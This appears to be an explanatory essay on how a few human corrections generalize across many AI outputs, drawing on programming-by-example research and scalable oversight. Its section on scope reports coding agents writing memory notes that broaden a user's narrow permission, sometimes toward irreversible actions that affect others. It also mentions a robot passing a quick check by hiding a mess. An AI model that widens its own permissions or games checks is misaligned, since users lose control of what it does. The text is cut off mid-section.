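# How a Few Human Corrections Generalize Across Many AI Outputs

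## What a correction is and why its reach is not fixed

People who supervise AI systems usually check only a small share of the outputs. They fix the mistakes they find and expect the system not to repeat them elsewhere. Each fix also changes outputs that nobody checks, and it can change too many of them or too few.

Suppose an AI assistant drafts 10,000 letters to a company's customers, and 2,400 of them contain an apology. A reviewer deletes the apology from one letter about a customer's late payment. That edit alone doesn't determine which of the other 2,399 apologies should also be deleted.

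At least three rules fit her edit. The assistant could stop apologising altogether. It could stop apologising when the customer is at fault, which is what she had in mind. Or it could stop apologising only in letters about late payment, where the customer is always at fault, but this rule would not cover customers' other mistakes.

| Rule the assistant learns | Letters that lose the apology | Apologies wrongly removed | Apologies wrongly kept |
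|---|---|---|---|
| Never apologise | 2,400 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Do not apologise when the customer is at fault (the rule she means) | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Do not apologise in late-payment letters | 300 | 0 | 300 |

All three rules produce the same text for the letter she edited, so she can't tell from that letter which rule the assistant learned.

A *correction* is a change, label or comment that a person uses to tell a system that an output was wrong and what would be right. Her deletion is a correction, and so is a remark like "this was the customer's fault, so don't apologise". The *reviewer* is the person who checks outputs and corrects some of them. The *scope* of a correction is the set of situations where it should apply, here the 600 letters. *Overgeneralization* means applying a correction outside its scope. For example, 1,800 customers would lose an apology that should have stayed if the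 rule were "never apologise". *Undergeneralization* means failing to apply a correction inside its scope, as when the late-payment rule leaves 300 unwanted apologies in place. A *misgeneralized correction* is the result of either error, where the assistant has learned a different rule from the one the reviewer meant.

A rule can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. "Do not apologise in letters about money" also fits the edit, but it would remove the apology to a customer whom the company charged twice and keep the apology to a customer who gave the wrong delivery address.

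The double-charge letter is a *near-scope case*, meaning that it resembles the letters in scope but the correction should not apply to it. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) generate such cases in *RLVF* to teach a language model where a piece of feedback stops applying. One of their examples is an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and nothing else. A request for a queue class in Python is in scope, and a question about the Haitian revolution is not. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is a near-scope case, because it mentions Python but a bare snippet would be a useless answer. A crude rule that applied the instruction to every prompt mentioning Python would handle the Haitian revolution question correctly but get this one wrong.

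### Scope and reach

A correction's scope depends on what the reviewer means, but its *reach*, the set of situations in which the system acts on it, depends on the system. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for the difference. For an interaction history H, sc(H) is the set of situations in which the preference or procedure learned from that history is warranted. For a stored memory m and an agent π, sc_π(m) is the set of situations in which the agent acts on the memory. Overgeneralization covers the situations in sc_π(m) but not in sc(H), and undergeneralization covers those in sc(H) but not in sc_π(m). In the letter example, the "never apologise" rule overgeneralizes to 1,800 letters, and the late-payment rule misses 300 letters it should apply to.

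The two sets can differ, and with current agents they often do. Liang and colleagues had users tell coding agents to stop asking for confirmation during small chores, such as deleting a stale to-do file. The agents then wrote themselves notes for later sessions. The researchers compared each note with the user's instruction on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

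Agents also make the opposite error and fail to apply a correction to later tasks. *TellOnce* (2026) argues that a user who has corrected a behaviour once should not have to repeat the correction in every new task. Agents using Mem0, an existing memory system, still failed 57.5% of the preference checks that applied to their work. This percentage is not comparable with the one from Liang and colleagues, who rated the wording of notes, while *TellOnce* counted what agents did. But together the results suggest that agents err in both directions, so a designer probably could not fix the problem just by making them apply every correction more broadly or more narrowly.

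An older result suggests that such a push has side effects. With the existing methods that Stephan and colleagues tested in 2024, the better a model followed feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed where it didn't. The models are long out of date, but it is still important to measure behaviour outside a correction's scope, because counting only the 600 letters in scope would give "never apologise" a perfect score.

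### Systems that repeat a user's edits

The problem is older than language models. In *programming by demonstration*, a system infers a general procedure from a user's example actions or edits. Text editors were an early application. Nix (1984), in *Editing by example*, described an editor in which the user gives a few examples of a text transformation and the system turns them into a program for the rest of the text. *Learning Text Editing Tasks from Examples* describes a more cautious design, in which the user edits one block of text, the system predicts the edits to the next block, and the user accepts or corrects each prediction. In Miller and Myers's *Interactive Simultaneous Editing of Multiple Text Regions*, the user edits one record and sees equivalent edits appear in all the others at the same time.

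Some tools of this kind only replay what the user did, while others guess at a generalization. Myers, in *Demonstrational Interfaces*, tells them apart by whether the system can propose a wrong action even when the user has made no mistake, which only a system that guesses can do. In the same way, the reviewer was right to make her deletion, but 1,800 letters may still come out wrong because the system has to guess how to generalize it.

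Myers also shows that a single demonstration can leave the user's intent ambiguous. Suppose a user wants an action to toggle a value and demonstrates it once, switching the value from off to on. The system cannot distinguish "toggle" from "always switch on" until the user demonstrates the action again with the value starting on. Myers warns that if the user overlooks a wrong guess, the system ends up with a faulty procedure.

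A system can't simply ask for more examples, mostly because people won't give them. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, in *Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit*, doubted that many users would sit through "hundreds or even tens of examples". These tools exist to save labour, and someone who has to make forty edits by hand to automate the next sixty has not saved much. Yet Lau and colleagues also wanted their editor to learn a wide variety of procedures, and the more rules a system can learn, the more examples it needs to single out the right one. In their example, a user removes a comment from a web page's code by pressing the delete key fifteen times. She might want to delete fifteen characters every time, but it is far more likely that she wants to delete everything up to the mark that closes the comment. SMARTedit has to favour the likelier rule before it has evidence for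 it, so it keeps track of every rule that still fits and gives some more weight than others.

Excel brought the idea to a mass audience. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) presents the method behind Flash Fill, which Microsoft introduced in Excel 2013. The user types the result she wants in one cell, and Excel fills in the rest of the column. This is *programming by example*, since the system receives only inputs and outputs, not the steps between them. According to Gantenbein, in *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*, the developers wanted Flash Fill to infer the user's intent from one example in most cases and almost never to need more than two or three. Gulwani illustrates the difficulty with a user who changes "Rick Rashid" to "Rashid, R." The R could be the initial of either name, so the system could change "Ann Rashid" to "Rashid,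 A." or "Rashid, R."

*Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* describes prototypes related to Flash Fill in which the user repairs a wrong output and the system learns again with the repair as an additional example. The repair is therefore a correction in the full sense. This only works for errors somebody notices, and according to the same paper, checking the results on a large spreadsheet can be cumbersome. *More on Formula by Example* (Solodkin, 2023) introduces a later Excel feature that offers the user a formula for the pattern it has recognised. A user who can read formulas can then inspect the rule as well as its results.

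### Training by repeated correction

*Interactive machine learning* means training a model through repeated rounds in which a user sees its behaviour and gives feedback. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), by Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, introduced the term to research on human-computer interaction. Their tool, Crayons, let people with no training in machine learning teach a computer to pick out part of a camera image, such as a hand. The user painted a few strokes over the hand and a few over the background. Crayons then classified every pixel and showed the result, and the user painted over the mistakes, which were often along the edges of the fingers.

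Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, contrast interactive machine learning with the ordinary kind, in which specialists collect a large dataset and train a model that may differ drastically from the last version. In interactive machine learning, the model updates immediately after the user's input, and each update concerns one aspect of its behaviour and changes the model only a little. Fails and Olsen, in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, had to modify standard learning algorithms to make them fast enough for an interactive tool.

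A model designed to answer after every brushstroke has to learn from little data, because it must answer after the first one. People also have limited patience for teaching. Amershi and colleagues recount a 2010 experiment in which a robot learned tasks by constantly asking its human teachers questions. The teachers found this annoying, and some reported that they had begun to "turn their brain off".

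Dudley and Kristensson (2018) point out in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* that an example the user did not mark is not necessarily a counterexample, but some systems treat it as one. ReGroup, a tool for sorting contacts into groups, treats a skipped contact as evidence that the person does not belong in the group.

Suppose the letter reviewer reads forty letters and edits one. If the assistant counts the other thirty-nine as approved, a single oversight can mislead it. For example, if she skimmed past an apology to a customer who had given the wrong address, that letter counts as evidence against the rule she means and for the narrow late-payment rule. If the assistant ignores the thirty-nine, it loses every apology she read and was happy with, which is the best evidence against "never apologise". The assistant can't safely use either policy without knowing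 how carefully she read.

Crayons showed the whole effect of a correction on the screen, so a user who had taught it the wrong thing saw the wrong pixels highlighted. This was a great advantage over the letter assistant, whose 10,000 letters nobody can see at a glance.

### Too few checks, or too weak a judge

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for supervising AI systems when human checks are too few, or human judgement too weak, to cover what the systems do. These two conditions come from different papers.

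In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss how a system can learn when careful checks are scarce. They imagine an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would settle each case, but the robot cannot ask about every object, and it may do harm through "bad extrapolations from limited samples". They propose studying a learner that sees its reward, the score it trains on, in only a small fraction of episodes, while researchers judge its performance on all of them. The letter assistant is in much the same position, with one edit to learn from and 10,000 letters to get right. They also suggest supplementing the rare careful checks with frequent quick ones, such as whether dirt is visible on the floor. However, a quick check can pass when a careful one would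 fail, for instance when the robot has swept the mess under the rug.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) cites that paper but focuses on systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. More checking time does not solve this problem, because a supervisor may examine a bad output and still approve it. The letter reviewer can tell a good letter from a bad one, so her main difficulty is the number of letters. But if deciding who was at fault took a contract lawyer, her deletion might itself be wrong, and an assistant that generalized it perfectly would spread her mistake to every letter in the scope she had in mind.

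### What the reviewer needs to know

A correction must also be stored somewhere to affect later letters. It can be stored in a *memory note*, which is text an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones, or through *fine-tuning*, which is further training that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The reviewer can open a note, find "do not apologise to customers" and see that it is too broad. She can't check weights this way, and Stephan and colleagues caution that fine-tuning a model in one context can change its behaviour unpredictably in others. However, Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how often agents later acted unsafely.

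The reviewer has to decide which letter to correct next, another late-payment letter or one about a wrong address, and whether to put the correction in a note or in the model's weights. She also needs a way to find out, without reading every letter, whether her edit changed 300, 600 or 2,400 of them.

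## How a system infers a rule from one or two edits

A system can generalize from an edit by listing every rule it might learn, removing those that don't fit the edit, and choosing what to do next by a vote among the rest. SMARTedit, a text editor that learns repetitive edits from demonstrations, works this way. *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (Lau, Wolfman and colleagues, 2001) describes the method in full.

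The *hypothesis space* H is the set of all the rules a system is able to learn. The *version space* VS contains the rules in H that agree with every correction so far. If D is the list of examples, and each example pairs an input i with the correct output o, then

VS = { h in H : h(i) = o for every (i, o) in D }

For the letter assistant, H might contain only the three rules about apologies. The reviewer's deletion leaves all three in the version space. If she also deleted the apology to a customer who gave the wrong address, that would eliminate the late-payment rule, which would have kept the apology.

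### Crossing out rules

In Lau and colleagues' example of deleting comments from a web page's code, the user first has to move the cursor to a comment, and this step is already ambiguous. In their file, the word "sample" happens to come just before the first comment. After she has moved the cursor there once, the version space includes these rules:

- move to row 4, column 21
- move forward 42 characters
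- move to just after "sample"
- move to just after "ample"
- move to just before the mark that opens a comment

All of them put the cursor in the same place in the first paragraph, but they disagree about the next one. SMARTedit applies every surviving rule to the new text and adds up the weights of the rules that give the same result. If P(h) is the weight of rule h, the weight of an output o for a new input i is

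P(o) = sum of P(h) over all h in VS with h(i) = o

SMARTedit's top guess, at 36%, is the end of the word "example" in the second paragraph, because "example" contains "ample". The user wants the start of the next comment, which ranks second at 26%. She asks for another guess and accepts it. This counts as a new example and eliminates "sample", "ample" and every rule about rows and columns. At the third comment, SMARTedit picks the right place with 93%.

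"Ample" won the first vote because of the *prior*, the system's preference among rules before it sees any correction. Lau and colleagues set this preference by hand. They made rules that search for text more likely than rules that count rows and columns, and made five-character search strings the most likely. This favored "Ample", which has five characters, over the four-character mark that opens a comment.

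A real editor has too many possible rules to list them all. Lau and colleagues therefore build large version spaces from small ones, which is the "algebra" in their title. A *union* pools different kinds of rule, such as text searches and row positions. A *join* strings steps together into a procedure. Two steps with 1,000 candidate rules each make a million possible procedures, but the system can store just two lists of 1,000 as long as the choice at one step doesn't restrict the choice at the other. It can shorten some lists further. For text searches, it keeps only the longest and shortest strings that still fit, since every string between them fits too.

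SMARTedit learned 18 of 30 editing tasks from one or two demonstrations. One of the researchers gave the demonstrations, so a novice would probably have needed more. The worst task, reformatting a long array of numbers, took nineteen. Two rules gave identical results on the first eighteen rows, and the wrong one had more weight. The nineteenth row was irregular, and the rules gave different results on it. If SMARTedit had been given that row early on, three demonstrations would have been enough.

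### When no rule is left

SMARTedit never restores a candidate rule it has eliminated from the version space, which makes it brittle. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) looks back on three systems for programming by demonstration and lists this brittleness among the reasons people did not want to use them. If the user makes a mistake in an example, or wants an edit the system can't express, the version space collapses, so SMARTedit makes no predictions and the user has to start again. In a study with six computer science students, participants' main complaint was that they couldn't undo several steps, which mattered because wrongly accepting one of SMARTedit's guesses could empty the version space.

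Suppose the letter reviewer is tired and deletes, by mistake, the apology to a customer whom the company charged twice. Both the rule she means and the late-payment rule would have kept that apology, so the assistant eliminates both. That leaves only "never apologise", the worst rule on its list, which the assistant now treats as certain. When she later approves an apology to someone else, the assistant eliminates that rule too and has none left.

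Even when an editor makes no mistakes, there can be no rule about the text of the letters that fits all her edits. Suppose she wants no apologies in letters to customers who are suing the company, but the letters don't mention the lawsuits. She deletes the apology from one letter about a double charge and keeps it in an identical letter, because only the first customer is suing.

McDaniel, in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, argues that when users teach by example, their behaviour often depends on variables in their heads, which they may assume are obvious. For example, a chess bishop's appearance doesn't suggest that it moves diagonally. McDaniel proposes letting users give hints. In Gamut, his system for building games, a user who demonstrates a character following a path also highlights the path, so that the system looks only for rules that involve it.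 The remark "this was the customer's fault" narrows the letter assistant's search in the same way, provided that the assistant can tell whose fault something was.

Lau and colleagues also suggested giving a contradicted rule a very small weight instead of deleting it. One mistaken edit would then make the right rule unlikely, and later edits could raise its weight again. They left this for future work because the shortcuts that keep the lists small rely on deleting rules.

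### How Flash Fill picks a program

Flash Fill, the Excel feature that fills in a column from an example or two, also keeps every rule that fits. Its rules are small text-processing programs in a restricted language that Gulwani designed. A program builds its output by joining pieces of text, each either fixed or copied from the input. It finds the text to copy by a pattern, such as "the second number" or "from the first comma to the second". Programs can also contain simple loops and conditions.

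The restrictions are deliberate. For example, a pattern cannot have the form "either this or that", because Flash Fill could not then list all the matching patterns efficiently. The 2011 version also had no data on what text means, so it could not turn a date into a day of the week. A user who wanted that had the same problem as the reviewer with the lawsuits.

Even this small language allows a huge number of programs that fit one example. If a user turns "(425)-706-7709" into "425-706-7709", the "706" might be the second number, the second-to-last run of letters or digits, or whatever stands between the first hyphen and the last. The hyphens might be fixed text or copies from the input. The output's twelve characters can also be cut into consecutive pieces in 2,048 ways.

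Gulwani's solution is to store the ways to produce each piece of the output instead of whole programs. The twelve-character output contains only 78 stretches of consecutive characters, and Flash Fill records all the ways to produce each stretch only once. It arranges the stretches in a graph that runs from the start of the output to the end, and every path through the graph is a program that fits the example.

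When the user gives a second example, Flash Fill builds another graph and keeps the programs that the two graphs have in common. If there are none, it puts the examples in separate groups and looks for a condition that tells the groups apart, such as whether a phone number has an area code. It then ranks the remaining programs. The 2011 version put simpler programs first, preferring those with fewer pieces and those that defined a position by a pattern rather than a fixed count of characters.

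The grouping gives Flash Fill some protection against the user's mistakes. In one of Gulwani's examples, a user shortens "Kimberly Jones" to "Kimberley, J.", with a stray "e", and gets two other names right. No program fits all three rows, so the misspelt row ends up in its own group, but no available condition separates it from the others. The prototype therefore treats the row as a probable slip and suggests "Kimberly, J." instead. This depends on the bad row looking like the good ones. If Kimberly had been the only person with a hyphenated surname, the prototype could have mistaken the typo for a special rule about hyphens.

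The prototype also ran all the surviving programs on every row to find doubtful cells. Where the programs produced more than one output, it filled in the top-ranked one and highlighted the cell. The user therefore only has to narrow the version space until the remaining programs agree on the rows she has, even if more than one program is left.

Correct outputs can hide a wrong rule. A colleague of Gulwani's had a list of web links with page views and wanted to keep the numbers only for links in a "pictures" folder. The prototype couldn't search for the word "pictures", yet it filled in the column correctly. When Gulwani looked at the program, he found that it kept the number for any link with six slashes, which only the picture links had. Every cell was right, so nothing on the screen could have revealed the problem. If someone reused the program on next month's links, a picture link one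 folder higher would have five slashes, and the program would wrongly give it a zero.

### How much the prior does

It isn't obvious that one or two examples should ever be enough. Learning theory gives a standard estimate of how many a system needs, and Lau and colleagues quote it for their own method. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule agrees with one random example with a probability of less than 1 − ε, and with m of them with a probability of less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the hypothesis space has |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

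m > (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For a million rules, an error of 1% and 95% confidence, this is (13.8 + 3.0) / 0.01, or about 1,681 examples. A reviewer who had already edited 1,681 of 2,400 apologies could just as well edit the remaining 719 by hand.

The bound is so high partly because it guarantees that every surviving rule is nearly right, whichever rule is the true one. SMARTedit and Flash Fill need only their top-ranked rule to be right, and only on the kinds of task people have. They can therefore learn from far fewer examples if the prior ranks the rules well, which makes the choice of prior very important.

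Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, measured how much the ranking of candidate programs matters. They kept Flash Fill's language and examples and changed only the ranking. Flash Fill needed an average of 4.17 examples per task with the old preference for simple programs and 1.48 with the new ranking. In a test on 123 tasks, it learned none from a single example with the old ranking and 91 with the new one. Even with all five available examples, it failed on 72 tasks with the old ranking and 4 with the new one.

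The simplest rule that fits an edit turned out to be a poor guide to what the user wants. Singh and Gulwani describe a user who changes "Roger" to "Mr. Roger". More than ten million programs fit this example, including some that take the "r" in "Mr." from the name. One that lower-cased the name's first letter would turn "Simon" into "Ms. Simon". Treating such short pieces as fixed text would prevent this error but cause another when a user changes "Mark Sipser" to "M.Sipser". There the "M" has to come from the name, or "Louis Johnson" becomes "M.Johnson".

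No simple rule of thumb handles both cases, so Singh and Gulwani had the system learn its prior, the ranking of possible programs, from other people's tasks. They collected tasks with several examples each and labelled a program correct if it fitted all of a task's examples and incorrect if it fitted only some. They then adjusted the weights of features, such as the length of a piece and whether its neighbours are fixed text, so that a correct program ranked first as often as possible.

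Designers can also build such knowledge in by hand. *Characterizing PBD Systems*, by Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby, describes Metamouse, a drawing program that generalizes from a single example. When a user drags a line onto a box, Metamouse has to guess which contacts she cared about. It ranks a point touching a point above a point touching a line, on the theory that precise contacts rarely happen by accident. It also ranks contacts that her action caused above those that already existed.

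### The letter example in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how the prior and the edits combine. Suppose that, before seeing any edits, the assistant gives a 50% probability to "never apologise", 20% to "do not apologise when the customer is at fault" and 30% to the late-payment rule. These numbers are invented, but a preference for blunt rules is plausible.

Suppose also that the reviewer picks her examples at random from the letters that her rule covers. "Never apologise" covers 2,400 letters, so the chance that she would pick any particular one is 1/2,400. For the rule she means it is 1/600, and for the late-payment rule 1/300. After n edits that all fit a rule,

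P(rule | edits) is proportional to P(rule) × (1 / size of the rule)^n

and a rule that contradicts any edit gets zero.

| Edits so far | Never apologise | Customer at fault (the rule she means) | Late payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| One late-payment letter | 14% | 22% | 65% |
| Two late-payment letters | 2% | 14% | 84% |
| Two late-payment letters and one wrong-address letter | 4% | 96% | 0% |

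After the first edit, the assistant no longer favours the rule "never apologise". If the user wanted to remove all 2,400 apologies, it would be something of a coincidence that her example came from the 300 late-payment letters, and a second example from those letters would be a bigger coincidence. But the second edit also lowers the assistant's confidence in the rule she means, because the narrowest rule that fits the edits always gains the most, and after two correct edits that confidence is lower than it was at the start.

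A single wrong-address letter fixes this by removing the late-payment rule. If she had edited that letter second, the intended rule would have reached 86% after two edits instead of 14%.

A better prior would also have helped. If the assistant had started by giving the intended rule a 60% probability and each of the others 20%, the intended rule would still have been the most likely after the first late-payment letter, at 57%.

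All of this assumes that she chooses her examples to illustrate the rule, but many reviewers work through a pile and correct what they find. If she does that, the sizes of the rules carry no information, because she would have edited the late-payment letter under any of the three rules when she reached it. The percentages then stay at 50, 20 and 30 however many late-payment letters she corrects. Correcting a wrong-address letter still eliminates the late-payment rule, but its 30% is divided between the other two in proportion to their existing shares, so "never apologise" leads by 71% to 29%. SMARTedit calculates this way, deleting the rules that don't fit and rescaling the rest.

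An assistant can make serious errors if it wrongly assumes how a reviewer chose her examples. Suppose someone gives her a stack of overdue accounts, and she corrects two late-payment letters because the stack contains nothing else. An assistant that assumes she hand-picked those letters becomes 84% sure of a rule that is too narrow. If she does pick her examples carefully and the assistant assumes she didn't, it misses much of the information her choices convey.

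The apologies she reads and leaves alone are evidence under either assumption, but older systems made little use of such evidence. Cypher and colleagues point out that it is hard to demonstrate a negative, for instance that you selected an object because it is not red. Two of the systems they discuss, TELS and Eager, got negative examples only when the user rejected a prediction.

### What language models have instead of a list

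A language model can infer a rule without eliminating candidates from an explicit list. When a user puts a few examples in the prompt, the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. If several patterns fit the examples, the one it continues seems to depend on preferences among features that the model picked up in training.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) measured these preferences in two versions of GPT-3 by giving each model sixteen labelled examples that two rules explained equally well. In one set, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. The researchers then tested the models on texts for which the two rules give different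 labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions strongly favoured sentiment over topic, and they also favoured it over features such as length or the final punctuation mark.

Further training, which a later section covers, can change how a model generalizes from examples in its prompt. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the plain version of GPT-3 tended to rely on shallow features, such as whether the same words appeared in both, while the version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions relied on the meaning.

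Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less favoured rule. Across all tasks, the instruction-trained version initially followed that rule in 30.5% of the test cases. When they replaced eight of the sixteen examples with ones that only the less favoured rule could explain, the figure rose to about 52%. In a version space, the first of those eight would have eliminated the other rule, but even with all eight, the model did not follow the less favoured rule in nearly half of the test cases.

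Explanations and instructions often had more effect than examples. A short explanation after each example, such as a note that the review ends with an exclamation mark, brought the average to about 64%. A plain instruction brought it to about 55%, though the same kind of instruction didn't help the version without instruction training. The effect also varied a lot with the feature. When the researchers wanted the model to sort texts by genre, naming the labels after the genres raised the share that followed the intended rule from 29% to 96% for government texts against fiction. Naming the labels after the feature made no difference for word overlap.

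A language model like this doesn't keep a list of candidate rules, so one mistaken correction can't eliminate them all, as it can in SMARTedit. But when that happened in SMARTedit, the user at least knew that something was wrong. A language model will normally produce an output even if a user's corrections contradict each other, and the user may never find out that they do.

A system can also combine a language model with the older method. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) had a model write many candidate programs for a set of examples. They ran each program, threw out those that got an example wrong and picked at random from the rest. The surviving programs are a sample from a version space, and the model's training acts as the prior. Because the programs were in Python, the hypothesis space was much larger than Flash Fill's. For instance, after seeing a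 few abbreviations of American states spelled out, the model could write a program that spells out the others.

Pretrained models did badly at this without further training. After fine-tuning on made-up tasks, the best model solved 82% of a hard set of text-editing problems, against 33% for Flash Fill. It almost never got the program right on the first attempt and needed tens or hundreds of tries. A correct program was among the candidates in 88% of the problems, but in the six points that separate this from 82%, a wrong program also fitted the examples and was picked at random.

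The prior mattered here as well. A smaller model solved 76% of such problems when the made-up tasks resembled the test problems. When Li and Ellis based the made-up tasks on a different, generally easier collection, its score fell to 59%.

Both studies are dated, and current models are far more capable than GPT-3, so we shouldn't expect them to show its habits or its percentages. More capability can give a model a better prior, as more data did for Flash Fill, but it can't make one edit fit fewer rules. A 2026 model that sees the reviewer delete one apology still has to favour some rule over the others. Most of the notes written by the coding agents that Liang and colleagues studied in 2026 were too broad, so current models may lean towards rules that are too broad. But those agents were generalizing from instructions in words, and their bias could be different for edits.

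Si and colleagues' test works without access to a model's weights, so the reviewer could use it on her own assistant. After her edit, she would check how the assistant handles one wrong-address letter and one double-charge letter. If both keep their apology, the assistant has probably learned the late-payment rule. If both lose it, the assistant has probably learned "never apologise". Only the rule she means removes the apology from the wrong-address letter and keeps it in the double-charge letter.

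## Choosing which outputs to correct and which edits should spread

The reviewer could find out which of the three rules her assistant has learned from two more letters, but she is unlikely to come across the right two quickly. After her first edit, 2,399 letters with apologies remain. About one in eight concerns a late payment, where all three rules delete the apology, so the assistant learns nothing from her review. Another one in eight concerns some other mistake by the customer, such as a wrong address, and the rest concern problems that weren't the customer's fault. If she read letters at random, she would need about eight on average to see one of each of those last two kinds.

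### Letters that split the rules

The assistant can shorten this by choosing which letters she reviews. It picks a letter where some of the remaining rules would keep the apology and others would cut it, then asks her whether it should stay. Her answer eliminates every rule that would have done the opposite.

Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, study which question a system should ask next. Finding the best possible sequence of questions takes far too long, so they start from a greedy method called *minimax branch*. For each question, it considers the least helpful answer, which is the one that leaves the most weight on the surviving rules. It then picks the question for which this remaining weight is smallest. If w(q, a) is the total weight of the surviving rules that give answer a to question q, the method picks

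q* = the question q that minimises (max over a of w(q, a))

The best letter to correct depends on how much weight each rule has. If the reviewer is working through a pile, her first edit leaves the weights at 50% for "never apologise", 20% for the rule she means and 30% for the late-payment rule. If the assistant assumes that she picked the letter to illustrate her rule, the weights are 14%, 22% and 65% respectively.

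| Letter shown | Rules that delete the apology | Weight left after the less helpful answer, if she works through a pile | The same, if she picked her example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | All three | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong address | "Never apologise" and "customer at fault" | 70% | 65% |
| Double charge | "Never apologise" only | 50% | 86% |

If she is working through a pile, the assistant should start with the double-charge letter, because it will then need 1.5 questions on average to find the right rule, compared with 1.7 if it starts with the wrong address. If she picked her example, it should start with the wrong address, which takes 1.35 questions on average instead of 1.86. With a poor prior, she therefore answers more questions on average, but she still ends up with the right rule as long as it was on the list, she answers correctly and the questions continue until one rule is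 left.

A system that chooses its questions badly can keep asking them without ever identifying the program the user wants. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the user wants a program that returns the smaller of two numbers, but the system only asks about pairs like 0 and 5, where the smaller number is always 0. The answers can never rule out a program that returns 0 every time. By contrast, asking about −1 and 1 eliminates at least five of the nine candidate programs, whatever the user answers.

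Real systems have too many candidates to check each one against each question. The text-editing problems that Ji and colleagues tested had about 10^25 possible programs on average. Their method, SampleSy, draws a random sample of the programs that fit the answers so far and looks for the question that best divides the sample. A sample of 20 programs worked almost as well as one of 5,000. A second version, EpsSy, stops early once one program is very likely to be right, and it returned a wrong program in 0.6% of runs.

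They compared both with random selection among questions on which surviving programs disagree. On 150 text-editing problems, random selection needed 4.1 answers on average, SampleSy 3.5 and EpsSy 2.9. On 16 harder problems from software repair, the averages were 13.0, 7.4 and 6.5. So careful selection saves few answers when a task is easy, and most of the benefit there comes from skipping questions on which all surviving programs agree.

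The sampling idea could carry over to language models. An assistant could write twenty candidate rules in plain English, apply each to the unread letters and show the reviewer a letter for which the rules give different results. This would help only if the rule she means, or something close to it, were among the twenty.

The computer answered every question correctly in these tests, and Ji and colleagues leave users' mistakes for future work. Such mistakes matter more when the questions are well chosen, because they are harder to detect. If the reviewer gives a wrong answer about a letter on which all the rules agree, no rule survives, so the assistant can detect the mistake. But a wrong answer about a letter on which the rules disagree eliminates the right rule and leaves others, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

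*Uncertainty sampling*, a standard method in machine learning, shows the person the case where the system's confidence is lowest. If the system measures confidence by a vote among the surviving rules, this is the same as minimax branch, because both pick the case where the most popular answer has the smallest share of the votes. The two can differ when the system measures confidence another way. For example, a language model might have low confidence about a letter because the letter's English is odd, which has nothing to do with the apology.

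Neither method can find an error that all the candidate rules share. In Gulwani's example of the links with six slashes, every cell was right, so the user had nothing to correct until different links arrived. The reviewer should therefore also read some letters picked at random. The random letters also let her estimate how often the assistant is wrong overall, which she can't do from letters it picked for being difficult.

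### Answering questions or browsing rules

A system could also show people the candidate rules and let them pick one. In a 2015 user study, Mayer, Soares and colleagues compared this with asking users questions (*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*). Their tool, FlashProg, extracts data from text files. The user highlights a few items, such as the authors in a bibliography, and FlashProg highlights the rest.

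FlashProg generates questions by swapping parts of its top-ranked program for alternatives and running the resulting programs on the file. It asks the user about the first place where their results differ, for example whether a name should be "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". The user can also answer that neither is right. FlashProg also describes its top program in English and offers up to five alternatives for each part, which users can browse.

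Twenty-nine people, nearly all with some programming experience, extracted data from a list of banks, a page of search results for chairs and a bioinformatics log. Each person worked on one file with the questions, one with the browser and one with neither. The researchers counted errors at 31 places where they knew a program was likely to go wrong.

People made fewer errors with the questions (p = 0.01) and probably also with the browser (p = 0.06), and neither slowed them down significantly. The difference in errors between the two wasn't significant, but people clearly preferred the questions. When the questions were available, 93% used them, while 45% opened the browser. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the questions 5.4 for usefulness and the browser 4.2.

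It isn't clear why the browser helped. Of the 13 people who opened it, nine did not report using the alternatives, which were its main feature. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people with the browser may have looked more carefully at the screen. More than 50 others dropped out before the last task, so the preferences come only from people who finished.

The browser's descriptions were hard to understand. In one, the stopping point was the "first occurrence of end of Camel Case in the second line". A current language model could describe a rule much more clearly, so browsing may now work better than it did in 2015. However, a question about a particular letter shows the reviewer what the rule will do to it, which even a clear description doesn't.

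FlashProg's questions covered only the file the user had loaded, and they did not make people more confident about running the program on other files. Their caution was reasonable, since two programs can produce the same output on one file and different outputs on another.

### Examples that people choose themselves

A reviewer who chooses the letters herself can use what she knows about the business, but she has to think of cases that distinguish her rule from similar ones. Many people find this hard. In his University of Maryland dissertation, *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example*, Lee (2017) studied people who taught a computer small tasks by typing inputs, outputs and the steps in between. He recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Of the 161 people who started, 30 finished, and most of those had little or no knowledge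 of programming.

Lee went through their 150 attempts at the five main tasks and found seven types of mistake.

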